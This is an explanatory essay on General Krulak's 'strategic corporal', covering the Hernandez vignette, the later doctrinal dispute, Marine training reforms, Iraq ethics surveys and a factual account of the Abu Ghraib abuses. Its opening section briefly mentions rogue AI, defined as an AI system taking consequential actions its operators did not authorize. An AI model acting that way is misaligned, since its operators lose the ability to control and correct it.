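# The Strategic Corporal: Junior Decisions with Strategic Consequences, from Infantry Squads to Defence against Rogue AI

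## Krulak's strategic corporal and how the term changed

A strategic corporal is a low-ranking person whose decision on the spot affects the outcome of a whole operation or policy. General Charles Krulak, who headed the US Marine Corps as Commandant from 1995 to 1999, coined the term in a magazine article, *The Strategic Corporal* (1999). A corporal has a low military rank and may lead a squad of about a dozen people. "Strategic" normally describes the decisions of presidents, ministers and top generals. Krulak joined the two words because he thought a young Marine filmed for television on a street corner could now determine whether his country's policy succeeded.

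The same problem arises outside the military. A pipeline controller can stop a whole region's fuel supply. A duty officer can send a missile warning to everyone in a state. An engineer on call at an AI company may be the first to notice rogue AI, meaning an AI system that takes consequential actions its operators did not authorize. Each employer has to decide in advance how much such a person may do alone and who is accountable for it. Soldiers have long argued over these questions, and much of their argument has centered on Krulak's phrase.

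In a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 10 October 1997, Krulak said that American troops would soon feed refugees, hold two warring tribes apart and fight a deadly battle, all on one day and within three city blocks (video in Small Wars Journal's *Back to the Future*, 2019). He added that such a war would need people "uncompromising in judgment and character" (reproduced in Dorn's *A Critical Analysis*, 2007). He named the strategic corporal later, in an article that Marines Magazine and Leatherneck, another magazine for Marines, both printed in January 1999.

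### Operation Absolute Agility

Krulak opens with a fictional story about Orange, a Central African country that has collapsed into tribal fighting and famine. US Marines are guarding food distribution in its capital, where Corporal Hernandez leads a squad at a distribution point that serves more than 5,000 people a day. Early one morning, a supply convoy reports that followers of a warlord named Nedeed are gathering by the river that divides the city. Second Lieutenant Franklin, the platoon commander, sends Hernandez's squad about four hundred metres north to block a road junction, Checkpoint Charlie. Corporal Sley, one of Hernandez's men, takes a small team to keep watch from a rooftop a hundred metres further on.

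The squad has plain rules of engagement, the orders on when and how soldiers may use force. Nobody carrying a weapon may pass. Anyone who has an automatic weapon or deliberately threatens a Marine counts as hostile.

Shortly after nine, Hernandez reports that the crowd at the checkpoint is unusually large and full of young men. He learns from Franklin that Nedeed's chief rival, Mubasa, is heading for the same junction, which puts the squad between two private armies. Franklin tells him to extend the roadblock and sets out with a second squad. When the young men start throwing rocks, Hernandez decides to close the road completely, and the crowd surges forward in protest. Then ground fire apparently brings down a relief agency's helicopter several blocks away. From the roof, Sley sees at least two survivors struggle clear and Nedeed's men running across the bridge. He asks permission to go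 to the crew at once. While Hernandez is still thinking about it, three vehicles carrying Mubasa's gunmen push through the crowd and up against the barricade, followed closely by a film crew. A rock cuts a Marine's face, a petrol bomb lands in the position, and the squad looks to Hernandez for a decision.

Krulak stops the story there and returns to it only at the end of the article, where Hernandez takes stock. He knows that Franklin is minutes away and that the helicopter lies in the sector of a neighbouring multinational unit, which has checkpoints on the route Nedeed's men must take. He also knows that a gunfight with Mubasa's men would probably kill civilians and put the relief mission at risk. He does not know what either warlord intends, or whether a rescue could work.

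So he tells Sley to stay on the roof and keep watching. He changes radio frequency and calls the Marine liaison with the neighbouring unit. That unit has already sent medics to the crash but has not heard that Nedeed is coming. Its troops will now reinforce the right checkpoints. By the end of the call, Franklin has arrived with the second squad and a respected local man who has mediated before. Mubasa's gunmen see that the odds have turned against them and withdraw. The mediator calms the crowd through a bullhorn, and the multinational troops reach the helicopter.

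The story is about a corporal's power, but Hernandez takes little forceful action in it. He turns down a rescue, holds his fire and makes a radio call. His orders would have allowed him to shoot, since Mubasa's men were brandishing automatic weapons and therefore already counted as hostile. These choices differ in reversibility, which is how fully, quickly and easily people can undo an action and its effects. Nobody could have undone a volley into that street, and Sley's rescue party would have been nearly as hard to recall once it met Nedeed's men. The radio call would have done little harm if Hernandez had misread the situation. It also had the longest reach of anything he did, meaning that it affected the most people, systems or organizations, because it led troops he did not command to change their positions. The most forceful step he took on his own judgement was closing the road, which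 made the crowd angrier.

Krulak made his corporal's decision easier, though, because help was close, the neighbours answered the radio, and waiting did almost no harm. If the lieutenant had been an hour away, or the neighbours had had no checkpoints, the same restraint might have left the survivors to Nedeed. That would have been a missed action, a failure to act against a real threat. If Hernandez had opened fire on gunmen who were only bluffing, that would have been a false action, an act against a threat that did not exist. Hernandez avoids both errors in the story, but Krulak wrote it knowing how it would end.

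### The three block war

Krulak called these conditions the three block war, in which Marines may face every kind of tactical problem within a few hours and within three adjoining city blocks. He had Somalia, Bosnia and Haiti in mind, and he told his readers to study *Black Hawk Down*, Mark Bowden's account of the battle of Mogadishu. He wrote that since 1990 the Corps had responded to a crisis about once every five weeks, three times its Cold War rate. He expected such crises to continue, with reporters present throughout, as people crowded into coastal cities, advanced weapons spread and weaker enemies looked for ways to avoid confronting American strength directly.

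His argument rests on a standard division of war into three levels. The tactical level is the single fight, patrol or checkpoint. The operational level is the campaign, in which commanders combine many such actions towards a goal. At the strategic level, national leaders choose the aims of the war and commit the means. Influence is supposed to run downwards. Marine Corps University's *Perspectives on Warfighting* says the decisions of national leaders "set the table" for the commanders below them. Krulak claimed that influence now ran upwards as well, and could bypass the operational level. Far from any senior officer, the individual Marine would often be "the most conspicuous symbol of American foreign policy", and what he did could have a strategic effect, meaning a change in the outcome of a campaign, a government's policy or a national economy.

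The Marines used the metaphor only briefly, and the Canadian forces then revived it in 2004–05 as a model for how they would operate abroad (Dorn and Varey, 2008, *Fatally flawed*). Franklin Annis, a US National Guard officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, regards this as the most damaging of several attempts to stretch the idea. Krulak had written of "mid-intensity" fighting, but the Canadians substituted high-intensity conflict, and no one can rebuild a city during a high-intensity battle there. Annis also points out that Canadian troops in Kandahar in 2006–07 died at twice the rate of American or British troops in Afghanistan. That figure is weak evidence against the concept, because Kandahar was among the most violent parts of the country. His more general objection is stronger. Krulak was describing what a squad might encounter, which gives a general staff little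 help in planning a war or in fitting ships and aircraft into it.

### Preparing the corporal and trusting him

Krulak proposed three steps for developing Marines like Hernandez. The first was to build character in recruit training and maintain it afterwards, because the hardest problems Marines met were as often as not moral ones. The second was professional education throughout a Marine's career, through schools, unit training and private study. The Corps had already begun some of this work by lengthening boot camp by ten days and adding the Crucible, a 54-hour endurance test, according to Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018).

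Krulak directed the last step, leadership, at the corporal's superiors at least as much as at the corporal. Many Marines believed that the Corps had slowly stripped its non-commissioned officers (its corporals and sergeants) of the latitude they needed. Krulak wanted to end micromanagement and the "zero defects mentality", under which any mistake counts against a career, and to give Marines the "freedom to fail". He also asked senior leaders to empower non-commissioned officers aggressively and hold them strictly accountable. Even a corporal with a fine character and an excellent education cannot use his judgment if his captain makes his decisions for him. Annis sums up all three steps as ways of developing the individual Marine, which leaves out what Krulak asked of the corporal's superiors.

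Krulak did not explain how a corporal can be both free to fail and strictly accountable. The natural reading is that superiors forgive honest mistakes and punish breaches of duty. That distinction is workable in training, but it is much harder to maintain when an honest mistake is on the evening news and a minister has to comment on it. The later dispute over the term arose from roughly this problem.

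Armies have two main ways of letting a junior person decide, and Hernandez benefits from both. Delegated authority is permission, given in advance, to take a defined action without asking a superior. His rules of engagement, for example, allow him to use force given certain facts. Mission command is broader. A commander tells subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to them. *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (Feltey, 2015), by a US Army lieutenant colonel, describes it as disciplined initiative at the lowest level. In the story, Hernandez warns the neighbouring unit because he understands why the Marines are in the city, though nobody ordered him to and no rule specifically authorised it.

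A list of permitted actions will always omit something, and it may permit something that would be disastrous in the circumstances, as the rule about automatic weapons nearly did. A purpose covers every case, but a frightened twenty-year-old can misread it. Mission command therefore depends on trust, which Feltey calls its bedrock, and soldiers usually earn that trust by training together in conditions close to combat. He complains that units often went to war in Iraq and Afghanistan under headquarters they had never worked with.

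### From capable leader to source of risk

By the time Feltey was writing, officers mostly used "strategic corporal" as a warning. He blames a gradual corruption of Krulak's idea, which he traces through the doctrine of three countries. The documents he collects only partly fit his account.

The warning is in fact older than the term. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Pub 3-07* (1995) set out US doctrine for "military operations other than war", such as peacekeeping and famine relief, and its first chapter has a section on the primacy of political objectives. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the rule, in bold type in the original, that these objectives drive such operations "at every level from strategic to tactical". As Feltey reports, the doctrine writers also cautioned that inappropriate actions by junior leaders could do political damage. He counts this as the first time that doctrine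 tied policy directly to what junior leaders did in the field. Krulak gave his speech two years later. The dangerous corporal thus reached print before the admirable one, which is awkward for anyone who holds that others spoiled a good idea. (The clumsy label for these operations did not last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-0* (2006) took in the older manual and discontinued the phrase.)

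Australian officers stayed close to Krulak's use of the term. In 2002 their Chief of Army, Lieutenant General Peter Leahy, announced that the era of the strategic corporal had arrived and asked for soldiers who combined mastery of warfare with political and media sensitivity. In 2005 Major Lynda Liddy defined the strategic corporal, in terms Feltey approves of, as a soldier who is expert in arms and knows that his decisions can affect both the mission and his country's reputation. In its account of her paper, Citizendium's *Strategic Corporal* quotes a passage that uses the term differently, for the "devolution of command responsibility to lower rank levels". This second sense concerns how authority is shared out, and a soldier can meet Liddy's definition without holding any devolved authority.

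Feltey dates the real change in the term to British doctrine on peace support operations, published in June 2004. The doctrine warned that media reports of a corporal's comments or actions might force ministers to make statements. Leaders in the capital might then want to direct the lowest tactical actions themselves, bypassing every headquarters in between. Feltey takes this to describe a corporal who blunders across the levels of war without understanding them, and whose influence for good or ill is random. That reading is harsh, because the passage he quotes warns at least as strongly that interference from capitals, which Feltey also deplores, may fragment international will and restrict the operation.

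The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 is even milder. Feltey quotes a passage that he credits to both this manual and a British one from 2010. According to the passage, the decisions of strategic corporals can have strategic consequences, "both good and bad", so senior commanders should provide training, education and clear statements of intent, and trust their subordinates to do the right thing. This is consistent with Krulak's view, but Feltey sees a change of emphasis from developing junior leaders to preventing their mistakes.

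In 2008 the Marine Corps issued a pamphlet called *The Strategic Corporal*. Its definition is very close to the original, describing a Marine who is skilled, ethical, mentally agile and "empowered by the trust and confidence of his seniors and subordinates". The introduction includes one sentence about how a Marine's tactical actions may have strategic consequences, and Feltey argues that this sentence alone was enough for the image of the bad corporal to replace that of the good one. It is hard to see how, since Krulak had made the same claim in stronger words in 1999. Between 2011 and 2014, new editions of the US manuals on joint operations and counterinsurgency left the term out, though Feltey thinks the fear behind it remained.

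The published doctrine was never as hostile to the corporal as Feltey's summary suggests. His better evidence comes from how people talked. In 2007 Josh Manchester observed in Small Wars Journal that the Marine Corps seemed to bring up the strategic corporal only when warning leaders about the press. In this usage, a Marine became a strategic corporal by blundering in front of CNN. Manchester found the connotation "almost always negative".

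Feltey explains the shift using the idea from Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* that ideas spread like epidemics. He identifies the likely trigger as the photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which CBS broadcast in April 2004. That trigger is plausible, but the epidemic theory adds little, because news coverage could explain the shift more simply. A corporal who causes a disaster may be on screens around the world by evening, while one who prevents a disaster leaves very little to report. If a real Hernandez had stayed calm at a real checkpoint, the food would have gone out as usual the next morning and no newspaper would have printed his name. Generals who learned about strategic corporals from the news would therefore have heard only about those who caused disasters.

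### Who answers for the corporal

Feltey and Annis agree that senior leaders who feared what a corporal might do took over decisions from their subordinates, which eroded the trust that mission command depends on. Annis describes a cascade in which every headquarters adds its own restrictions to those it receives. Feltey's most concrete example comes from Afghanistan, where battalion commanders needed permission from the division commander, a general two levels above them, for any operation larger than a platoon (a few dozen soldiers). The fear of corporals had thus also taken decisions away from battalion commanders, who are normally lieutenant colonels with well over a decade of service.

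Feltey does not try to count how often this happened. He had commanded a battalion and served at a coalition headquarters in Kabul, so he knew the procedures he was describing, but he offers only testimony and one example. He also cannot show that fear of a corporal's mistake was the motive. A general might centralize decisions because he wants fewer civilian deaths, or because modern communications make it possible.

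The two men disagree about the remedy. Feltey wants to remove every reference to the strategic consequences of tactical actions from the manuals. He writes that such warnings are about as useful as telling a motorist that his car may affect global warming. He also thinks the corporal's power is a myth, and he examines four notorious crimes by American soldiers to argue that policy errors decide wars. Annis would keep the term and teach officers what Krulak meant by it. He sees Abu Ghraib as an argument for the original programme, because the guards there belonged to an Army unit that had never had the preparation Krulak recommended.

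Karl Eikenberry, a retired lieutenant general and former US ambassador to Afghanistan, considered what the same events meant for senior commanders. He argued in the Washington Quarterly in 2013 that breaches of discipline by junior troops had led to catastrophic consequences in this century's wars. He concluded that if one corporal's failure can wreck a strategy, commanders should spell out that risk when they offer plans to civilian leaders. If the risk is too great, they should change the approach, and if they accept it, someone must be responsible for it. Eikenberry noted that the President had repeatedly had to apologize to the world for the misdeeds of American troops. He wrote that either the doctrine needed rethinking or theatre commanders had to answer for such failures when they became frequent.

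Feltey treats this essay as the prime example of the myth at work, and expects it to encourage senior commanders to bypass the chain of command and direct junior soldiers themselves. The worry is reasonable, because a general who will lose his post over the act of a corporal he has never met has a strong motive to leave that corporal nothing to decide. But in the passage that Feltey quotes, Eikenberry asks commanders to count the corporal's possible failure as part of the plan and to answer for choosing it, not to control corporals more tightly. A commander can do this by choosing an operation that will survive one bad decision at the checkpoint, without taking any decisions away from the corporal there.

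## Training junior leaders to decide

### Krulak's reforms

Krulak was overhauling Marine training well before he published the story of Corporal Hernandez. As Commandant, he raised entry standards, lengthened boot camp, began teaching values to all Marines and added the Crucible as the final major test of recruit training. He wanted young Marines who could decide well when they were tired, frightened and unable to reach an officer.

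*Why General Krulak is the Marine Corps' Greatest Strategic Leader* (Berris, 2011) reports that Krulak raised the share of recruits with a high-school diploma from 90% to 95%. Jobs were plentiful at the time, and the Army and Navy had missed their recruiting targets even after relaxing their own diploma standards. Krulak thought a more exclusive Corps would attract better people.

He explained the Crucible in a July 1997 *Marine Corps Gazette* article, reprinted in Marine Corps University's *Legacy of Belleau Wood*. He expected Marines to fight in scattered groups, in cities and among civilians, and wrote that they "must be good decision makers". He had brought in psychologists to describe the generation he was recruiting. They told him young Americans were looking for standards and accountability and wanted to lead, so he thought a harder test would suit the recruits as well as the Corps.

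In the eleventh of twelve weeks, recruits go through the Crucible, a 54-hour test with little food or sleep. They march more than 40 miles and work through 32 stations that test physical toughness and mental agility. The drill instructor swaps his broad-brimmed hat for a helmet or soft cap and becomes a team leader and mentor. In the final week he reviews the experience with the recruits and points out where teamwork and values got them through. Krulak wrote in *Changes in Boot Camp*, a 1997 letter to the Los Angeles Times, that "no one makes it through alone". According to MCRD Parris Island's *Modern Day Warrior*, a history of the Corps's recruit depot in South Carolina, he wanted to balance a combat mindset with the core values of honor, courage and commitment.

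Most of this trains endurance and teamwork, which Krulak named as the main purpose of the events. The problem he gave Hernandez was quite different. A recruit on the Crucible knows he has to finish the march, but Hernandez had to decide whether to act at all, and his best decision was to refuse a rescue that a brave and loyal Marine was begging to attempt.

The infantry schools told Krulak that the new Marines performed better and got into much less trouble on leave. He called these results preliminary but declared in the same sentence that the Corps had clearly "hit the mark". But the Corps had also lengthened boot camp, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the Crucible.

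In *We Make Marines*, Becker (2013) gave 248 recruits at Parris Island a 47-question survey before and after the Crucible. Their scores for honor, courage, critical thinking and identity as Marines rose. Becker took this as support for Krulak's theory, but it is fairly weak support because recruits who have spent eleven weeks hearing what a Marine should value know which answers their instructors would like. Recruits may also rate their critical thinking more highly without being any better at telling a bluff from an attack.

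### Practising the decision itself

A tactical decision exercise, which Marines call a tactical decision game, comes closer to Hernandez's problem and needs little more than a sketch map. An instructor describes a situation, leaving out facts the player would like to have, and sets a time limit, often only a minute or two. When time runs out, the player gives his orders aloud, as he would to his squad. The group then critiques his decision.

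Suppose a corporal has nine Marines at a roadblock outside a clinic. An ambulance due at two o'clock appears at twenty past, from the wrong direction, with two men in the cab instead of the usual one. It is 200 metres away and not slowing down. The platoon commander does not answer the radio, and the corporal has sixty seconds to decide what to do. He might tell one Marine to fire a warning flare, two to drag wire across the road, and the rest to take cover and hold their fire unless the ambulance breaks through the wire.

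In the critique, the instructor asks the corporal why he drew the line at the wire, what he thought the second man was doing there and who was supposed to keep trying the radio. He asks anyone who would have opened fire at once what he would do if the second man proved to be a nurse, and anyone who would have waved the ambulance through what he would do if it carried a bomb. Then the instructor changes one fact, perhaps by putting a crowd of patients behind the roadblock, and restarts the clock.

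Such a problem may have several defensible answers. The players learn to notice their assumptions and, while there is still time, to prefer a step they can reverse, such as the flare, to one they cannot. Krulak's story about Hernandez works much the same way, with the reader as the player. Players can also repeat the exercise every week with new facts because it takes few resources, while a Marine goes through the Crucible once.

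### Kennedy's complaint

In *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare*, Kennedy (2002) wanted these games to be as common as physical training. Paul Kennedy, a Marine lieutenant colonel studying at the Corps's School of Advanced Warfighting, accepted Krulak's picture of the future almost entirely but complained that the Corps had not acted on it. In his view, the Corps recruited its future corporals poorly and trained them too little, and neither of its two Schools of Infantry taught tactical decision-making.

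He traced the trouble to how the Corps sorted its recruits. Although 63% of recruits scored in the upper half on the military aptitude test, about half of the infantry came from the lower half. The Schools of Infantry sent their best graduates to guard duties, such as protecting embassies, before they filled the fighting battalions. Within the infantry, high scorers went first to the crews of heavier weapons and last to the ordinary riflemen, who were the Marines most likely to end up leading a squad. Kennedy, too, put the share of recruits with a diploma at 95%, so his account is compatible with Krulak's success in recruiting. Krulak had raised the standard for the Corps as a whole, but the Corps then steered many of its ablest recruits away from the rifle squads.

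Training did not make up the difference. A rifleman spent 30 to 34 days learning basic skills at the School of Infantry. Marines often took the squad leaders' course, the one Kennedy most admired, when their time leading a squad was nearly over. Battalions routinely gave up training time for other tasks. Many of the best Marines left after four years, partly because a sergeant with six years' service earned about $1,900 a month, roughly half what most police officers made.

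Kennedy proposed to screen recruits for leadership under stress, lengthen enlistments to six or eight years, raise pay and promote only those who showed independent judgement. He pointed to the corporals and sergeants who served before the Second World War, older career men who had learned their trade in small wars much like those Krulak described. In his account, the Corps later adopted a wartime system that relied on rapid turnover of young leaders, and never gave it up.

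He draws on personnel figures, official training standards and professional experience, but does not show that high scorers make better decisions at a roadblock. His one historical example, that men from the lowest category became dangerously incompetent soldiers in Vietnam, supports keeping a minimum score but is little help in comparing average recruits with good ones. He is more convincing about practice. A corporal who has never had to make decisions aloud, with limited time and someone to question him afterwards, will have to decide under pressure for the first time in front of a real crowd.

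Younger officers raised some of the same grievances with Lieutenant General Robert Neller, who summarized their views in a 2011 letter that Marine Corps University also reprints. They complained that irrelevant and badly taught classes took up time in the few months before a deployment. They also felt that the Corps treated them as if they knew nothing when they came home, even though it had trusted them with other people's lives abroad.

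### Australian arguments for education

Australian writers have asked for broader preparation. In 2005 Major Lynda Liddy named two requirements, skill in arms and a sense of what is at stake for the mission and the country's reputation. Skill in arms is easier to test, since an instructor can assess a soldier's shooting on a range in an afternoon but has no comparable test for awareness of reputation. A soldier who has too much of that awareness may also hesitate when he ought to act.

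After the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Lovell and Baker (2017) returned to the problem in *The Strategic Corporal Revisited*, a collection of essays. Lovell, who teaches future officers in Canberra, distinguishes training from education and wants more education. Because nobody can say what the next war will be like, he prefers all-round soldiers to specialists and recommends that they study politics, law, history, anthropology and languages. Kennedy had also wanted Marines to study languages and international relations, mainly because he thought exposure to a wider range of opinion led to more mature decisions.

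Another contributor, Richard Adams, doubts that better courses would be enough. He argues that defence bureaucracies habitually stifle independent responsibility, and that a soldier will not learn to judge for himself in an institution that rewards compliance. His argument is close to Krulak's old complaint about micromanagement. Anthony Moffitt, an Australian sergeant with eleven operational deployments, agrees and blames elitism among officers. In *The Strategic Corporal Revisited*, a review of the book, Jordaan (2017) summarizes Moffitt as saying that senior officers claim strategic successes for themselves and blame failures on junior leaders.

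Samuel Chan's chapter is a useful corrective to all of them. Singapore sent 492 people to Afghanistan between 2007 and 2013, chose narrow specialist tasks for them and achieved its aims, chiefly stronger relations with Washington, without relying on strategic corporals. A government that can choose its part in a war so carefully has less need to prepare a corporal for everything, although other countries' corporals still have to hold the checkpoints.

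Evert Jordaan, the reviewer, strongly recommends the book but points out that it does not discuss how to train individuals, teams or units. It therefore leaves open how much training and how much education a soldier should have. This is a serious gap in a book about preparing people to decide, and a commander with six months before a deployment would learn little from it about how to use that time.

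### Whether preparation changes conduct

The US Army had some evidence of how its troops behaved from a survey conducted in Iraq in August and September 2006. The mental health specialists who ran it included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time. General George Casey, the US commander there, had requested the assessment, according to *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

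Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported the survey results for the American Forces Press Service, the Defense Department's own news service. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a member of their own team for unethical behaviour. One in ten said they had mistreated a non-combatant or damaged property needlessly. That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim by Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, that troops who had such thoughts were not acting on them, which she credited to good leadership and training.

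The true share was probably higher. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13% of soldiers in the same survey admitted to needless damage to property alone. Another survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 had almost the same results. In May that year, Pollock said the Army was adding more battlefield ethics to its courses for junior leaders, but Warner and colleagues note that nobody had developed a systematic programme by the middle of the year. Congress also wanted a plan, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covered strategies for improving the training.

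The general commanding the division responsible for central Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him, and a team led by the division's psychiatrist designed it in October 2007. Soldiers had said in discussion groups that slide presentations did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders. So the team built a session of 60 to 90 minutes around short clips from war films, including *Platoon*, *Black Hawk Down* and *Three Kings*. Each leader taught the leaders directly below him, who taught those below them, until the training reached everyone. A script kept the main points consistent, and leaders tied the discussion to whatever their unit was dealing with that week.

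Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Their "before" figures came from 397 soldiers in the brigade who answered the 2007 survey three or four months into a 15-month deployment. The training took place between December 2007 and January 2008. Three to four months later, the researchers drew 500 names at random from the brigade, and 421 soldiers filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

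| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
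| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are large changes for an hour or so of discussion. The fall in hitting and kicking could be chance, since it was from 24 soldiers to 14. Reports that units bent or ignored the rules of engagement hardly changed, though they were already rare. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen a comrade mistreat someone and 20 had stopped a comrade from doing so. Afterwards the numbers were 12 and 12, which suggests that soldiers may have acted on what they had learned. The published figures do not show whether the 12 who saw mistreatment were the same 12 who stopped it.

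These findings all rely on what soldiers chose to report about themselves. To encourage honesty, the researchers asked about damage or blows "when it was not necessary", which left each soldier to judge what was necessary. But a soldier who has recently heard his sergeant condemn looting may be more willing to condemn it in a survey, whatever he does on patrol. It is especially easy for soldiers to say they would report a friend.

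The whole division received the training, so the study also had no control group of untrained soldiers who answered the same questions at the same times. The two surveys sampled different soldiers, and nobody could link their answers. Something other than the training could therefore explain the difference between the surveys. Warner and colleagues reply that earlier surveys had shown no improvement in conduct as a deployment went on, and that conduct should if anything have worsened, because the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the best predictor of misconduct. Once they allowed for combat, post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict misconduct.

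Their own figures leave room for doubt. They asked soldiers about combat over the whole deployment so far, yet the share who said they had come under attack or ambush was 50% after three or four months and 51% after ten months or more. The share who had searched homes went from 28% to 27%. Some kinds of exposure did increase (19% had fired their weapons by the first survey and 26% by the second), but not by much for so many extra months. If the heaviest fighting came early, the second group was describing three quieter months, when there should have been less misconduct with or without training.

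The study is still worth taking seriously. The large change in whether soldiers knew how to respond is the result that training could most plausibly produce. The sessions seem to have made leaders' expectations much clearer, and they probably improved behaviour by an amount that this design cannot measure.

### What a corporal cannot rehearse

Troops in Iraq repeatedly had to search villages and deal with angry families at doorways. A sergeant who had done both could tell a private what to do and, that same evening, whether he had done it. Judgement improves when situations recur and feedback comes quickly, and the ambulance exercise tries to create those conditions artificially. A corporal also needs suitable equipment, because however well he has trained, with only a rifle he can do little except shoot, threaten to shoot or stand there. Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni's Marines had faced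 hostile crowds on an earlier tour with nothing but rifles and bayonets, so he asked for non-lethal weapons before leading the operation that covered the UN's withdrawal from Somalia in 1995.

Predicting the distant effects of a decision is much harder to practise. Whether a photograph from a checkpoint brings down a minister depends on people the corporal will never meet and on what else is in the news that week, and the outcome may not be known for months. An instructor can warn the corporal that such things happen but cannot mark his forecast, because the instructor could not predict the outcome any better either. In Lovell and Baker's collection, Siobhán Wills points out that corporals and sergeants in peacekeeping missions sometimes take decisions that affect the whole mission without the political and legal knowledge that should inform them. She asks for better human rights training,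 supportive superiors and thorough reporting.

More schooling could have taught Hernandez to think of the unit next door before he sent his men to the helicopter, but not what that unit had already done or still did not know. He found that out because he had a radio, knew whom to call and got an answer.

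## Abu Ghraib and the dispute over whether junior acts change wars

Corporal Charles Graner was a guard at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad. On 7 November 2003 prisoners there rioted over food distribution, and US military police moved seven supposed instigators to a block of hard-walled cells. According to Feltey, who wanted to remove the concept of the strategic corporal from doctrine, Graner thought the seven needed to be taught a lesson. He and other junior guards stripped them, punched them, forced them into sexual poses and photographed one another beside them.

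Guards abused prisoners on other nights too. Major General Antonio Taguba led an inquiry in early 2004, and his report, *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" between October and December 2003. Guards kept prisoners naked for days, piled them up and jumped on them, and frightened them with unmuzzled dogs, one of which severely injured a man. They stood a hooded prisoner on a ration box and attached wires to his body as if to electrocute him. Taguba also believed prisoners who described beatings with a broom handle, threats of rape and a sexual assault with a chemical light.

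### Training and supervision

The guards came from the 372nd Military Police Company, part of the 320th Battalion. Taguba found that neither unit had received any training in detention work before going to Iraq, and that few soldiers, if any, had access to a copy of the Geneva Conventions. Military police bound for the American prison at Guantanamo Bay had received ten days of training. In Iraq, the brigade relied on reservists who happened to work as prison guards at home. But soldiers don't need training to know that they may not jump on a pile of naked prisoners. The lack of training better explains the guards' confusion over what interrogators could ask of them than it explains the acts in the photographs.

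Supervision was just as poor. Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, the brigade commander, told Taguba that she regularly visited her prisons, but her aide's calendar did not support this and many soldiers rarely saw her. She had one battalion guarding 6,000 to 7,000 prisoners at Abu Ghraib and another guarding about 100 at a site for important captives. In May 2003, four soldiers from the 320th Battalion beat prisoners at Camp Bucca, another prison in Iraq. Taguba found no evidence that Karpinski or the battalion's commander reminded their troops of the rules afterwards.

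Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed a second inquiry, the Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations (2004), led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. The panel reported that Abu Ghraib had about 90 guards for as many as 7,000 prisoners in October 2003. Guantanamo had roughly one guard per prisoner. Abu Ghraib also came under frequent mortar fire, and its guards had to escort supply convoys as well as watch the cells.

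These conditions did not make the abuse inevitable. Taguba praised two other battalions in Karpinski's brigade for running their prisons well, one of them with almost no guidance from her headquarters. Schlesinger's panel compared two shifts in the same cellblock and concluded that the notorious acts would not have happened if the non-commissioned officers on the night shift had behaved more like those on the day shift. The day shift presumably worked under the same policies and in the same crowded building. A few corporals and sergeants therefore accounted for much of the difference, and these were the ranks Krulak had said the Marine Corps should prepare and trust.

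### What the guards thought they could do

Several guards told investigators that interrogators had encouraged them. Sergeant Javal Davis said he had heard intelligence staff tell guards "Loosen this guy up for us" and "Make sure he has a bad night". He understood that the intelligence staff later complimented Graner on how quickly prisoners were breaking down. Davis had never seen written rules for that part of the prison. He did not report the abuse because he assumed someone would have objected if it went beyond the guidelines, and because the wing belonged to military intelligence.

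Davis was a suspect and had good reason to spread the blame. But Taguba also had other witnesses, and he concluded that interrogators had asked guards to "set the conditions" for questioning, although Army rules kept guards out of interrogations. A review by the Army's senior military policeman, completed in November 2003, had found that the brigade had no orders to do this. Taguba agreed that the brigade had no such order, but found that the practice had developed at lower levels.

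Schlesinger's panel accepted that intelligence staff had directed some of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, but said the photographed acts were not part of any authorized interrogation and were not aimed at prisoners of intelligence interest. One participant said the guards had acted "just for the fun of it". The distinction may have been less clear on the night shift. When investigators asked Specialist Sabrina Harman about the man on the box, she said her job was to keep prisoners awake and that intelligence staff wanted them to talk.

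The panel traced some of the confusion to decisions much higher up. In December 2002 Rumsfeld approved, for Guantanamo only, 16 interrogation techniques that were not in the Army's manual. He withdrew most of them six weeks later, after the Navy's chief lawyer raised concerns, and issued a new list in April 2003. Meanwhile, interrogators brought harsher methods to Iraq from Guantanamo and Afghanistan. The officer in charge of interrogation at Abu Ghraib drafted guidelines that nearly copied those used by special forces in Afghanistan.

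On 14 September 2003 Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the commander in Iraq, authorized a dozen interrogation techniques beyond those in the manual, five of which were also not on the Guantanamo list. His superiors at Central Command considered the policy unacceptably aggressive, and he rescinded it on 12 October. Its replacement largely followed an outdated edition of the manual, which let interrogators control a prisoner's heating, food and clothing.

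Almost all of Taguba's witnesses placed the serious abuse in late October and early November, after Sanchez had withdrawn his harshest policy. According to the panel, no approved procedure ever allowed the kinds of abuse that took place. But a guard who took away a prisoner's clothes at an interrogator's request could honestly have thought this was allowed, and he had no clear written rule to check. The panel found no evidence of a policy of abuse from senior officials, but it found "both institutional and personal responsibility at higher levels".

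### Publication of the photographs

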